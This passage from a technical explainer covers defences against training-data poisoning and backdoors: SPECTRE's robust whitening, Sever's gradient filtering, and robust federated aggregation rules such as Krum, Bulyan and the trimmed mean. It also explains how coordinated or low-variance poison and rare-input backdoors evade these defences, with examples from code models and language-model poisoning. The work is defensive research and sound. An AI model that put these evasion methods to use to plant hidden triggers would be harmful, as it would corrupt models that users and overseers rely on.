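where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimated mean and covariance of the clean examples. In the sticker example, whitening reduces the variance in the camera direction from 100 to 1 and leaves the sticker direction at about 5. The sticker direction now has the greatest variance.

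But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. Using the covariance of the whole class would also divide the sticker direction by 5, removing its excess variance. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes the general argument that after whitening with an ordinary covariance, all directions have equal variance, so the top one is effectively random.

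SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator that assumes clean representations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The estimator searches for a quadratic function of the data that varies more than it would under a Gaussian, discards the examples with the most extreme values, and estimates the covariance again. It stops when it finds no such function.

The number of examples needed to estimate a covariance accurately grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had about 5,000 examples per class, each with 4,096 activations, so SPECTRE first uses PCA to reduce the representations to k dimensions. The reduction can lose the poison's direction if k is too small, and the covariance estimate becomes unreliable if k is too large. In one of their tests k had to be at most 55, and in another it had to be at least 85. SPECTRE therefore tries many values and keeps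 the one that gives the highest average outlier score. This found 98.2% of the poison on average, compared with 76.5% when they fixed k at 20.

The last step is the scoring. Let S be the covariance of the whitened class, poison included, and ‖S‖ its largest variance in any direction. The score is

τ_i = z_iᵀ Q z_i / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

where I is the identity matrix, tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries, and the exponential is a matrix exponential. Q gives more weight to directions with more excess variance. With α = 0, all directions count equally and the score depends only on the example's distance from the estimated clean mean. With a very large α, only the top direction counts, as in the plain method. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, because poison sometimes stands out in one direction and sometimes in several. With 500 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger,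 scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while α = 4 left none.

The table gives attack success rates from their main tests.

| Trigger | Poisoned images added to 5,000 clean | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
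| Three pixels | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Striped pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |
| Striped pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 91.6% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE also worked on clean-label poison. In the version where 62 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 86%, the plain method found none of them and SPECTRE found all 62.

Most of the gain comes from the robust covariance. Of 125 images poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, Hayase and colleagues found none without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust one. The ordinary covariance did less harm than the theoretical argument suggests, and in one clean-label test it worked as well as the robust one.

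Hayase and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE succeeded "in all regimes we tested on", but their appendix includes failures. With three-pixel triggers and 125 dogs labelled as cats, SPECTRE found one poisoned image, and the attack success rate rose from 53% to 67%. With 500 aeroplanes labelled as trucks, it found 374, but the attack still worked 58% of the time. They suspect that the network had already merged the poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined. If so, better whitening of that layer would not help, because whitening can only magnify existing differences. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

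### Guessing how much to remove

In these tests, Hayase and colleagues told both methods the true amount of poison. A real defender has to guess it.

Suppose the traffic-sign company has ten classes of 1,000 photographs, with 50 stickered stop signs in the speed-limit class. If the company correctly guesses that 50 are poisoned, the plain method removes 75 photographs from each class, or 750 in total, and at least 700 of them are clean. If it guesses 100, the method removes 1,500, of which at least 1,450 are clean. If it guesses 20, the method removes only 30 per class, so at least 20 poisoned photographs remain even if the ranking is perfect.

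For a large data set, overestimating the amount of poison may do less harm than underestimating it. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* also tested each attack separately, with spectral signatures set to remove 15% of each class. On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy over seven attacks fell from 91.9% to 91.1%, or by about 1.4 percentage points without one attack whose undefended network was unusually inaccurate. The average attack success rate fell from 79% to 22%, but an attack that used a small patch in the corner of the image still worked 89% of the time, so removing more data did not make up for a poor ranking of suspicious examples. The study also warns that removing examples can disproportionately harm rare kinds of data, which average accuracy may not show.

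Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) say in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that it is impractical to assume a poison rate. They tested spectral signatures on models that summarise program code, removing a fixed share of the training data. The attack success rate averaged 78% after they removed 10% of the data and 67% after they removed 15%, with overlapping margins of error.

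The number of directions used for scoring mattered much more when poison was rare. At a poison rate of 1% of the whole set, the attack success rate averaged 98% when Le and colleagues used one to three directions, and 11% when they used ten or more. This fits the variance formula, since rare poison adds too little variance for its direction to rank among the top few. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions was slightly better, but the differences were within the margins of error. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate therefore has to guess two settings.

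Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed was a poor predictor of whether the attack would survive retraining (a rank correlation of 0.31). The clean share of the remaining data was a much better predictor (0.76). A defender cannot calculate either share without knowing which examples are poisoned.

SPECTRE discards fewer photographs by filtering only the class with the highest average outlier score, so the traffic-sign company would lose 75 photographs instead of 750. In Hayase and colleagues' tests, it chose the right class every time the attack success rate was above 33%. But it always filters exactly one class, so it would discard photographs even if the data were clean, and if attackers had poisoned several classes, it would leave the poison in all but one.

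## Filtering by gradient with Sever

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE rank training examples by their representations, so they need a neural network. A simpler model, such as a linear spam filter, has no hidden layer, but any model that learns by reducing its errors has gradients. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) ranks examples by their gradients, using nearly the same calculation as spectral signatures.

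Sever is a robust meta-algorithm that can wrap almost any learner, meaning any procedure that takes a training set and returns fitted parameters, such as least-squares regression or gradient descent. Sever runs the defender's learner, examines the gradients at the fitted parameters, removes some examples and runs the learner again. A company with a working spam filter can therefore keep its existing training software.

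### What the attacker can change

Sever's theory assumes a strong attacker who sees all n clean examples drawn from some distribution before replacing some of them with anything. The attacker can replace at most a share ε of the whole training set, or εn examples. In Huber's older contamination model, the attacker only adds bad examples and cannot choose which clean ones to delete. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved their theorem for the stronger attacker but ran their experiments with attackers who only added examples.

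### The algorithm

Let g_i be the gradient of example i. Sever repeats these steps:

1. Run the learner on the remaining examples to get parameters w.
2. Compute every example's gradient at w and subtract the average gradient, ḡ.
3. Find the direction, v, in which the centred gradients vary most (their top singular vector).
4. Give each example the score τ_i = ((g_i − ḡ) · v)².
5. If the average score is below a threshold, stop and return w.
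6. Otherwise, pick a random number T between zero and the highest score, remove every example that scores T or more, and return to step 1.

The average score is the variance of the gradients along v, so Sever stops when no direction has unusually high variance. With the random cut-off, Sever always removes the example with the highest score, and removes an example with half that score half the time. The expected number of examples removed from any group is therefore proportional to the group's total score. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the poison accounts for at least half of the total score whenever the average is above their threshold, as long as two thirds of the data remain. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones. With a probability of at least 90%, Sever removes no more than 11εn examples altogether, which is up to 11% of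 the data at a poison rate of 1%.

### Why a harmful fit shows in the gradients

When the learner finishes, the average gradient over all the training examples is close to zero, because otherwise a small change to the parameters would reduce the error further. Suppose the poison has pulled the parameters to a place that is bad for clean data. The clean gradients then have an average of some length G, pointing back towards better parameters, and the poisoned gradients must cancel it. Since there are fewer of them, each must pull harder. Their average length in the opposite direction is

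G(1 − ε)/ε

or 99G at a poison rate of 1%. This imbalance adds G²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance along that line. If Sever has stopped because no direction has a variance above Kσ², then

G ≤ σ √(Kε/(1 − ε))

and the clean gradient must be small. The poison can avoid a large variance only by doing little harm to the average clean loss. The full proof also has to allow for clean examples that Sever removed by mistake. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), all known methods for estimating an average from corrupted data depend on some version of this fact: if the corrupted sample still has a small enough variance in every direction, its average is close to the true one.

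### The guarantee

The theorem has two conditions, which must hold at every setting of the parameters. First, the clean examples' gradients must have a variance of at most σ² in any direction (in matrix notation, a covariance of at most σ²I). Their average must also lie within σ√ε of the true average gradient, the one an unlimited supply of clean data would give. With a probability of at least 90%, Sever then returns parameters w for which

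‖∇f̄(w)‖ ≤ γ + O(σ√ε)

where f̄ is the average loss on the clean distribution, γ is the learner's own inaccuracy, and O(·) hides a constant factor. (This form assumes that the learner may choose any parameters. If there is a boundary, the condition applies only to directions that stay inside it.) A point where the gradient is zero is called a critical point, so Sever finds something close to a critical point of the clean loss.

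The number of parameters, d, does not appear in this bound. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that naive outlier removal tolerates a poison rate of only about 1/√d, which is 0.1% for a model with a million parameters.

A critical point isn't always a good model. If the loss is convex, with a single valley, a small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex, so Sever can return a poor critical point and still satisfy the theorem.

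### Poison at two distances

Suppose a company trains its spam filter on 10,000 emails and an attacker planted 200 of them, a poison rate of 2%. Suppose also that the clean emails' gradients in one direction follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

If all the poisoned gradients lie at 10, the average of the whole set is 0.2, and each poisoned email scores 9.8², or about 96. A typical clean email scores about 1. The variance is about 2.9, so Sever would filter if the threshold were 2. Because the poisoned emails share the highest score, any random cut-off removes all 200, along with about 106 clean emails on average. The variance then falls back to about 1, and Sever stops.

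If the poisoned gradients lie at 2 instead, the average is 0.04 and each poisoned email scores 1.96², or about 3.8. About 5% of the clean emails score at least as high, so a cut-off low enough to remove the 200 poisoned emails would also remove about 490 clean ones. But the variance is only 1.06, so Sever stops without removing anything, and the poison shifts the average gradient by 0.04.

The threshold matters a great deal. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe it as the clean variance times a constant greater than 1, but their proof uses 12. With a threshold of 12, even the poison at 10 would stay in the data. Sever would start filtering only if the poison were about 24 away, where it would shift the average by almost half a standard deviation. The theorem's hidden constant is large enough to allow this, so the proven guarantee is much weaker than what a defender could hope for with a lower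 threshold.

### Why the error cannot shrink faster than √ε

No filter could improve on the √ε in the theorem without assuming more about the clean data. Suppose a clean distribution has variance σ², and someone moves a fraction ε = 0.01 of it out to a distance of 10σ. The average shifts by 0.1σ, which is √ε times σ, and the variance only about doubles.

A defender who sees the resulting data and knows only that clean data have a variance of at most 2σ² can't tell whether the distant 1% are genuine. The true average is 0.1σ if they are genuine, perhaps emails in a language that few customers use, and 0 if an attacker planted them. Because the data are identical in both cases, any method must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong by at least 0.05σ in at least one of them. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the extra data would also be identical.

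The same argument works at any poison rate. A share ε of poison at a distance of σ/√ε shifts the average by σ√ε and again only about doubles the variance, so cutting the poison to a quarter only halves the unavoidable error. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) confirms that σ√ε is the best possible error under this assumption, up to constant factors, even with unlimited data. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives an efficient method that matches this limit for every poison rate below one half.

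A stronger assumption about the clean data allows a smaller error. If clean data have tails as thin as a bell curve's and the defender knows their covariance, *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* gives the best possible error as around ε√log(1/ε). At a poison rate of 1%, that is about 0.02σ instead of 0.1σ, ignoring constants. An example 10σ from the mean is almost certainly poison under this assumption, because a bell curve produces practically none at that distance. SPECTRE makes a similar assumption about representations. If the assumption is false, the defender may delete the emails in the rare language.

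### The attacks that broke earlier filters

Sever's main test was against attacks that had already defeated simpler filters. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied availability attacks, which lower overall accuracy, on linear classifiers. Each of the five filters they tested had stopped every earlier attack they tried.

| Filter | Examples it removes | Why coordinated poison can pass |
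|---|---|---|
| L2 | Far from the average of their class | The poison stays within the allowed distance |
| Slab | Far from that average along the line between the two class averages | The poison stays within the allowed distance |
| Loss | Those the model fits badly | The model gains a lot by fitting a tight group |
| SVD | Those with a large component outside the data's main directions | A tight group can become one of the main directions |
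| Nearest neighbours | Far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Poisoned examples are one another's neighbours |

Koh and colleagues let the attacker add 3% poison and had each filter discard 5% of each class. The error rate still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. They concluded that such filters suit independent errors such as random noise, but an attacker can coordinate all the poison. They also proved that for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker can do as much damage with all the poison at two distinct points, one in each class.

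The attacker in these experiments knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss function or optimisation algorithm from the one the attacker expected, the loss filter significantly reduced the damage. The other four filters did not benefit. Keeping the training procedure secret may therefore help, but only if the filter depends on that procedure.

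Coordinating the poisoned examples is less useful against Sever. A tight group of them can evade a filter that measures distances to neighbours, but their gradients tend to point the same way, which increases the variance that Sever measures. The SVD filter discards examples that lie outside the main directions of the data, whereas Sever looks for poison along the top direction of the gradients.

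### Sever in experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version of Sever than the one in their theorem. It removes a fixed share of the highest scorers in each round, for a fixed number of rounds, instead of using a random cut-off and a stopping rule. They set this share from the true poison rate, which a real defender would have to guess, as they would with spectral signatures. For spam, they also scored the two classes separately.

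The experiments compared Sever with six alternatives. One was no defence. Four each removed one kind of example: those far from the average, those with a high loss, those with long gradients, or those whose gradients were far from the average gradient. The sixth, RANSAC, fits models to random subsets and keeps the best one. The table gives poison as a percentage of the clean data, and lower figures are better.

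| Data | Poison | No poison, no defence | Sever | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam (error rate) | 1% | 3% | 7.4% | 13.4–20.5% |
| Drug discovery (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

On the spam data, Sever is a clear improvement but not a full defence, since about 41 poisoned emails, 1% of the 4,137 in the training set, still more than doubled the error rate. Sever's advantage was smaller on the drug-discovery data, where the model predicts protein activity. The poison added 0.19 to Sever's error there, compared with 0.28 for the best alternative, and Sever did better only above a poison rate of about 5.5%. When Diakonikolas and colleagues designed the poison to fool the alternatives, most of those defences did worse than no defence because they mostly removed good data. They report that Sever's error remained relatively small when they tuned the poison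 against it instead.

Sever is most usefully compared with the filter that removes examples whose gradients are far from the average gradient. That filter uses the same gradients but measures their distance in all directions at once. The Enron emails have 5,116 features. If gradients varied independently in that many directions, each with a variance of 1, their squared distance from the average would be about 5,116, give or take about 100. Shifting a poisoned gradient by 10 in one direction would add 100 to that, which is barely noticeable. Along that direction alone, the same gradient would be 10 standard deviations from the average.

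At 3% poison, Sever's worst error on the spam data rose to 13.5%. It stayed at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks but was much higher for the other six. The reason lies in the classifier's loss function, the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y(w · x))

Here x is the email's features and y is its label, +1 or −1. If the classifier gets an email right by a wide enough margin, the loss and its gradient are both zero. Some of the poisoned emails had zero gradient after the first fit, so their scores didn't identify them as poisoned. Once Sever had removed other poisoned emails, the new classifier got these wrong, and they received high scores. But the experiment allowed only two rounds of removal. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% under all six attacks.

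This explains the failure well, but Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing the results on a clean test set. A defender without one would not know to add another round. They generated their spam attacks with a method that Koh and colleagues had developed against older filters. They tried many settings and reported the results where Sever did worst, which is a reasonable test, but an attack designed against Sever might do better. They describe Sever as suitable for neural networks, but tested it only on linear models.

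### How much data the guarantee needs

These experiments are separate evidence from the theorem, which needs far more data than they used. For linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee from about d⁵/ε² examples, where d is the number of features. The drug-discovery data have 410 features, so at 10% poison the guarantee needs about 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants, and the training set had 3,084. For classifiers with the hinge loss, the excess loss in the guarantee grows as ε^(1/4), which is about 0.32 at 1% poison. That is large, because a classifier with all its parameters set to zero has an average hinge loss of only 1.

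In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2025) reduced the amount of data needed for convex losses and corrected an error in Sever's general result on sample size. Their main objection is that Sever's analysis assumes too much about individual examples. Every example's loss must change smoothly with the parameters, and there must be a limit on how fast it can move away from the average loss. If a few examples can have extreme values, that limit may not exist even when the average loss is smooth, and Sever's data requirement can become infinite.

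Sever also needs a single set of clean examples that is well behaved at every setting of the parameters. Gao and colleagues' method estimates the gradient robustly at every step of training, always at the nearest point of a fine grid of parameter settings. It therefore needs a well-behaved set only at each grid point, and the set can differ from point to point. With D as the width of the permitted range of parameters, Gao and colleagues prove that the loss exceeds the minimum by about

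D(σ√ε + σ√(d/n))

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of the poison, and the second is the ordinary cost of having only n examples. Once n reaches about d/ε, the poison's term dominates. For the Enron data at 1% poison, that would be about 500,000 emails, over 100 times as many as the experiment used. Gao and colleagues also prove that no method can do better under these assumptions, so the √ε remains.

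Other recent work extends the guarantees to related problems under similar assumptions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) studies models that must also cope with a change in the data after deployment. The error from poison again grows as σ√ε when clean data have bounded covariance, and as ε^(1/4) in a hinge-loss example. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) analyses faster training with robust gradients, but under Huber's weaker contamination model and for losses that curve upwards in every direction.

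*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that, for linear regression, any method needs a stronger assumption about the inputs than bounded covariance. Sever's regression theorem assumes that the inputs' fourth moments are also bounded, which restricts how often extreme inputs occur.

### Why the guarantee does not cover backdoors

All these bounds concern the average loss on clean data. An attacker who wants a backdoor is not trying to raise that loss.

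Suppose the spam filter is linear, with one parameter for each word, and an attacker uses a nonsense word as the trigger. No ordinary email contains the word, so its count is zero in all the clean data. Changing its parameter so that every email with the trigger passes as "not spam" therefore changes neither the average clean loss nor its gradient. If the parameters without the backdoor are a critical point, so are the parameters with it, and Sever's theorem allows Sever to return either. The argument barely changes if the trigger occurs in one ordinary email in a million, since getting all such emails wrong would raise the error rate by only 0.0001 percentage points.

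*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) defines a successful backdoor through two risks, one on clean inputs and one on triggered inputs. Sever's theorem limits only the harm on clean inputs, which a backdoor attacker already wants to avoid.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that such backdoors exist for linear classifiers when clean data leave some directions unused, such as the direction for the nonsense word. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the poison rate can be vanishingly small. This resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that poisoning a language model takes a near-constant number of documents, although the proof covers a much simpler setting.

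Sever could still remove a backdoor if the poisoned gradients stood out. But it measures gradients after fitting, and a model that has learned the backdoor well fits the poisoned examples well. In Manoj and Blum's setting, some classifier gets every clean and poisoned training example right. If it does so by a wide enough margin under the hinge loss, every gradient is zero and Sever cannot rank the examples. The hidden emails in the Enron experiment were detected because the classifier got them wrong once other poison had been removed. Backdoor examples need not conflict with the clean data, so further rounds may not expose them. The losses normally used for neural networks rarely produce gradients of exactly zero, so some trace of the backdoor may remain, but the theorem does not guarantee that Sever will find it.

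An attack's harm to average loss also depends on how many ordinary inputs it affects. Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker must change the model substantially to raise its average error, but needs much less control over the training data to attack a few inputs. Attacks on a small subpopulation of ordinary inputs fall between these two kinds, and later researchers have tested Sever against them.

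Some natural learning problems cannot be backdoored because their memorization capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum define this capacity as, roughly, the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which a model could assign arbitrary labels without changing its answers on ordinary data. In other problems, a limit on the size of the parameters can prevent the model from fitting both the clean examples and enough poisoned ones. The training loss then cannot reach zero, so a defender who expected a perfect fit can tell that something is wrong, but not which examples to remove. Manoj and Blum also prove that, under certain assumptions, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to identifying the poisoned examples.

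## Robust averaging of updates from many contributors

In each round of federated learning, a server sends the current model to a group of contributors, such as phones or hospitals, and averages the updates they compute from their own data. Each update is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict the next word and Apple's Siri uses it to recognise speech. Distributed learning, which splits training across many machines, works similarly.

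The server never sees the training data, so it can't cluster the examples' representations or remove individual examples as Sever does. It can only evaluate whole updates. A malicious contributor may poison its local data and then compute its update as instructed, or it may send an arbitrary update, which researchers call model poisoning. Most of the attacks in this section are model poisoning, so their success does not show that poisoned data alone would also succeed.

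A plain average offers no protection against model poisoning. If nine honest updates add up to S, a tenth contributor can make the average equal any chosen U by sending 10U − S. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single contributor can likewise control any weighted average with fixed non-zero weights. In this field, "Byzantine" describes contributors who may do anything, through malice or broken hardware.

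### The rules that replace the average

Let n be the number of contributors, f the number of malicious ones, and x_i the update from contributor i.

The simplest rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle one of the n numbers that contributors sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean, in the form that Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed, discards the largest and smallest share β of the numbers and averages the rest:

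g_k = (1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) Σ x, summed over the values that remain for parameter k

The median tolerates any share of malicious contributors below one half. The trimmed mean tolerates a share of up to β, which must also be below one half.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, chooses one whole update and discards the others. It gives each update the score

s(i) = Σ ‖x_i − x_j‖²

where the sum runs over only the n − f − 2 updates nearest to x_i, and it chooses the update with the lowest score. A rule that added up the distances to all the other updates would fail against two colluding contributors, because one could drag the centre of the whole group away while the other stayed close to that centre. Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires n > 2f + 2, so Krum tolerates slightly less than half. A variant, Multi-Krum, selects several updates this way and averages them.

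*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) showed that training can provably converge and still produce a bad model. One reason is that Krum measures distance over all the parameters together, so a large change to a single parameter barely affects the distance. A filter on gradient distance is similarly poor at detecting poison that Sever can detect.

Bulyan, the remedy from the same work, combines both approaches. It runs Krum repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median, which excludes extreme values. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3, which limits malicious contributors to just under a quarter of the total.

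The geometric median is the point z that minimises

Σ α_i ‖z − x_i‖

where α_i is the weight of contributor i, for instance its share of the data. The distances are not squared, so a remote update pulls no harder on z than a near one. This rule tolerates malicious contributors with less than half of the total weight.

The geometric median also suits servers that must not see individual updates. Because a single update can leak private data, many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum or average. This prevents the server from running Krum, which needs the individual updates. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, compute an approximate geometric median from a few secure averages, using three times the usual amount of communication. Their method requires even malicious contributors to follow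 the protocol during the averaging.

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit τ before averaging:

x_i → x_i · min(1, τ / ‖x_i‖)

Clipping each update to a length of at most τ before averaging has no fixed share of malicious contributors at which it breaks down. Among n contributors, f malicious ones can together add at most fτ/n to the length of the average.

### Ten contributors and one parameter

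Suppose eight honest contributors send values for one parameter that average 1.0: 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. Two malicious contributors who want to lower the result could both send −50 or both send 0.7.

| Rule | Malicious contributors tolerated, out of ten | Both send −50 | Both send 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | −9.2 | 0.94 |
| Median | 4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, two cut from each end | 2 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
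| Krum, with f = 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Norm clipping at 1.5 | no fixed number | 0.5 | 0.94 |

With a single parameter, the geometric median is just the median. Bulyan would need an eleventh contributor to tolerate two malicious ones.

All the robust rules limit the damage from −50, and a person looking at the numbers would also notice the attack. When both attackers send 0.7, nothing looks wrong, because an honest contributor also sent 0.7. The trimmed mean is exactly as far off as before, and Krum does worse. It picks the honest contributor's 0.8 because the two malicious values are close to it. The plain average is closer to 1.0 than either the trimmed mean or Krum's choice.

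An error of 0.083 hardly matters while honest contributors agree that the parameter should rise by about 1. But late in training, honest updates average close to zero and still vary across contributors. The same error, repeated every round, can then determine which way the parameter moves.

### What the guarantees promise

Tolerating malicious contributors means that the error stays bounded, not that it disappears. For an exact geometric median with a share θ of malicious weight, Pillutla and colleagues cite the bound

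‖(geometric median) − z‖ ≤ 2 · (1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ) · (largest distance from z to an honest update)

for any point z, including the honest average. With 20% malicious weight, the result may be up to 2.7 times as far from the honest average as the most distant honest update. With 45%, it may be 11 times as far. The guarantee is only as tight as the honest updates are close together.

Yin and colleagues worked out how small the error can be when everyone's data come from the same distribution. If each of n contributors has k examples and a share ε of the contributors is malicious, then for strongly convex losses (those that curve upwards in every direction) no method can have an error below about

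(1/√k)(ε + 1/√n)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 contributors, 400 examples each and 10% malicious, this is 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.01. Recruiting more honest and malicious contributors in the same proportion reduces only the second term. Giving each contributor more data reduces both, because honest updates then agree more closely and leave less room to hide. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, and so does the median if each contributor has enough data.

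The error here grows in proportion to ε, compared with √ε for Sever, but this improvement depends on stronger assumptions about how often extreme gradients occur. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the methods when the defender assumes only that gradients have a variance of at most σ² in any direction. Under that assumption, the median and trimmed mean cannot avoid an error of about σ√(εd), where d is the number of parameters, while the best possible error is about σ√ε. For a model with a million parameters, the first is about 1,000 times the second, because the median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately and let through many small biases that add up.

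### Updates within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. It keeps every parameter of the malicious updates within the ordinary spread of honest ones, whereas earlier attacks and defences had assumed that malicious updates must be far from honest ones to do harm. The attacker needs no access to honest contributors' data, so a server cannot rely on keeping honest updates secret.

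Krum has trouble with such updates because they can be closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to one another. If honest updates vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². An update that differs from the honest average by half a standard deviation in every parameter has a squared distance of only about (1 + 0.25)dσ², or 1.25dσ², from a typical honest update, so Krum is likely to choose it.

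Baruch and colleagues tested two attacks on CIFAR-10 with 51 contributors. In the first, 20% of the contributors were malicious and tried only to ruin the model. In the second, 24% were malicious and planted a backdoor triggered by a small pattern of bright pixels. Without an attack, the model's accuracy was 59.6%.

| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy, first attack | Attack success rate, backdoor | Clean accuracy with the backdoor |
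|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

The falls in the first column must be relative, though Baruch and colleagues do not say so, because accuracy cannot drop 66 percentage points from 59.6%. The network trained with Krum was therefore right about 20% of the time, on a task where guessing gives 10%. Even when only 5% of contributors were malicious, accuracy with Krum fell by 33%.

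The plain average did best because it dilutes an attack. If a fifth of the contributors send updates shifted by the same amount, the average moves by only a fifth of that amount, whereas Krum may adopt the whole shift. The plain average is still not a good defence, because a more aggressive version of the backdoor attack on MNIST reached a 100% success rate against it, and a single crude update can destroy it. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker could also assign one contributor to break the plain average and the rest to evade robust rules.

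The network in these tests was weak, which probably helped the attacker. Honest contributors' updates vary more when the task is hard and the model has not learned it well. Baruch and colleagues found that the same shift did less damage on MNIST, where the network reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack.

Other researchers also broke these rules. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) attacked four supposedly robust methods on four real data sets and substantially increased their error rates. It also adapted two defences from ordinary data poisoning. One worked well in some cases, but neither was reliable. In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed attacks that reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 60 times as much as earlier ones. They also proposed a new defence, divide-and-conquer, and report that it was 2.5 to 12 times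 more resilient than existing methods. Because they were evaluating their own defence, an independent attack would be a better test.

Even these attacks may understate the problem. *PoisonedFL* (2024) points out that they coordinate malicious contributors within each round but not across rounds, which limits their effect. In the ten-contributor example, a bias that pushes the parameter down in one round and up in the next largely cancels out, while a bias in the same direction every round accumulates.

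### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) tested norm clipping on handwritten characters and found that it considerably limited the backdoor attacks known at the time. Without a defence, an attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious contributors. The paper warned that an attacker who took part in several rounds might find a better strategy under the same norm limit.

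*Attack of the Tails* (2020) countered with backdoors that affect only rare inputs, which few honest contributors have in their data. Honest updates therefore do little to correct the model's behaviour on those inputs, and an attacker can build up the backdoor through small updates over many rounds. When the attacker controlled the updates and kept them small enough, the attack got past all five defences in the study. Krum even strengthened the attack, because it sometimes discarded honest updates and accepted the malicious one.

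A contributor who could only poison local data was less dangerous, because training on that data usually produced a longer update than normal, which clipping shortens. The backdoor also tended to fade when honest contributors had the same rare inputs with correct labels. A defender could therefore recruit contributors with more varied data, but would have to guess which rare inputs an attacker will choose.

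### When honest contributors have different data

Most of the guarantees so far assume that honest contributors draw their data from the same distribution, but in practice their distributions differ. A phone owner who types in Welsh sends updates unlike those of an English speaker, and a server may misclassify the Welsh speaker as an attacker.

Suppose ten contributors each send a server an update for one parameter. Eight updates are 0, two are 1, and exactly two contributors are known to be malicious. If the malicious ones sent the two 1s, the honest average is 0. If they sent two of the 0s, the honest contributors sent six 0s and two 1s, and their average is 0.25. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any rule for estimating the honest average must be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. Asking every contributor for more data would not help, because the differences between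 honest contributors' updates reflect real differences in their data.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express this cost in terms of G², a limit on the average squared distance between honest contributors' gradients and their mean. Earlier work had shown that, in the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient of the honest loss below roughly

(f/n) G²

at the end of training. The honest contributors' disagreement sets a minimum error that more rounds of training cannot remove.

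Allouah and colleagues compare rules using a robustness coefficient, κ. A rule has coefficient κ if its squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. Ignoring constant factors, with 1 malicious contributor out of 100, κ is about 0.01 for the trimmed mean but about 1 for Krum, the median and the geometric median. Krum's coefficient stays high however few attackers there are, because it always relies on one contributor's update, which can't represent all the others when contributors differ.

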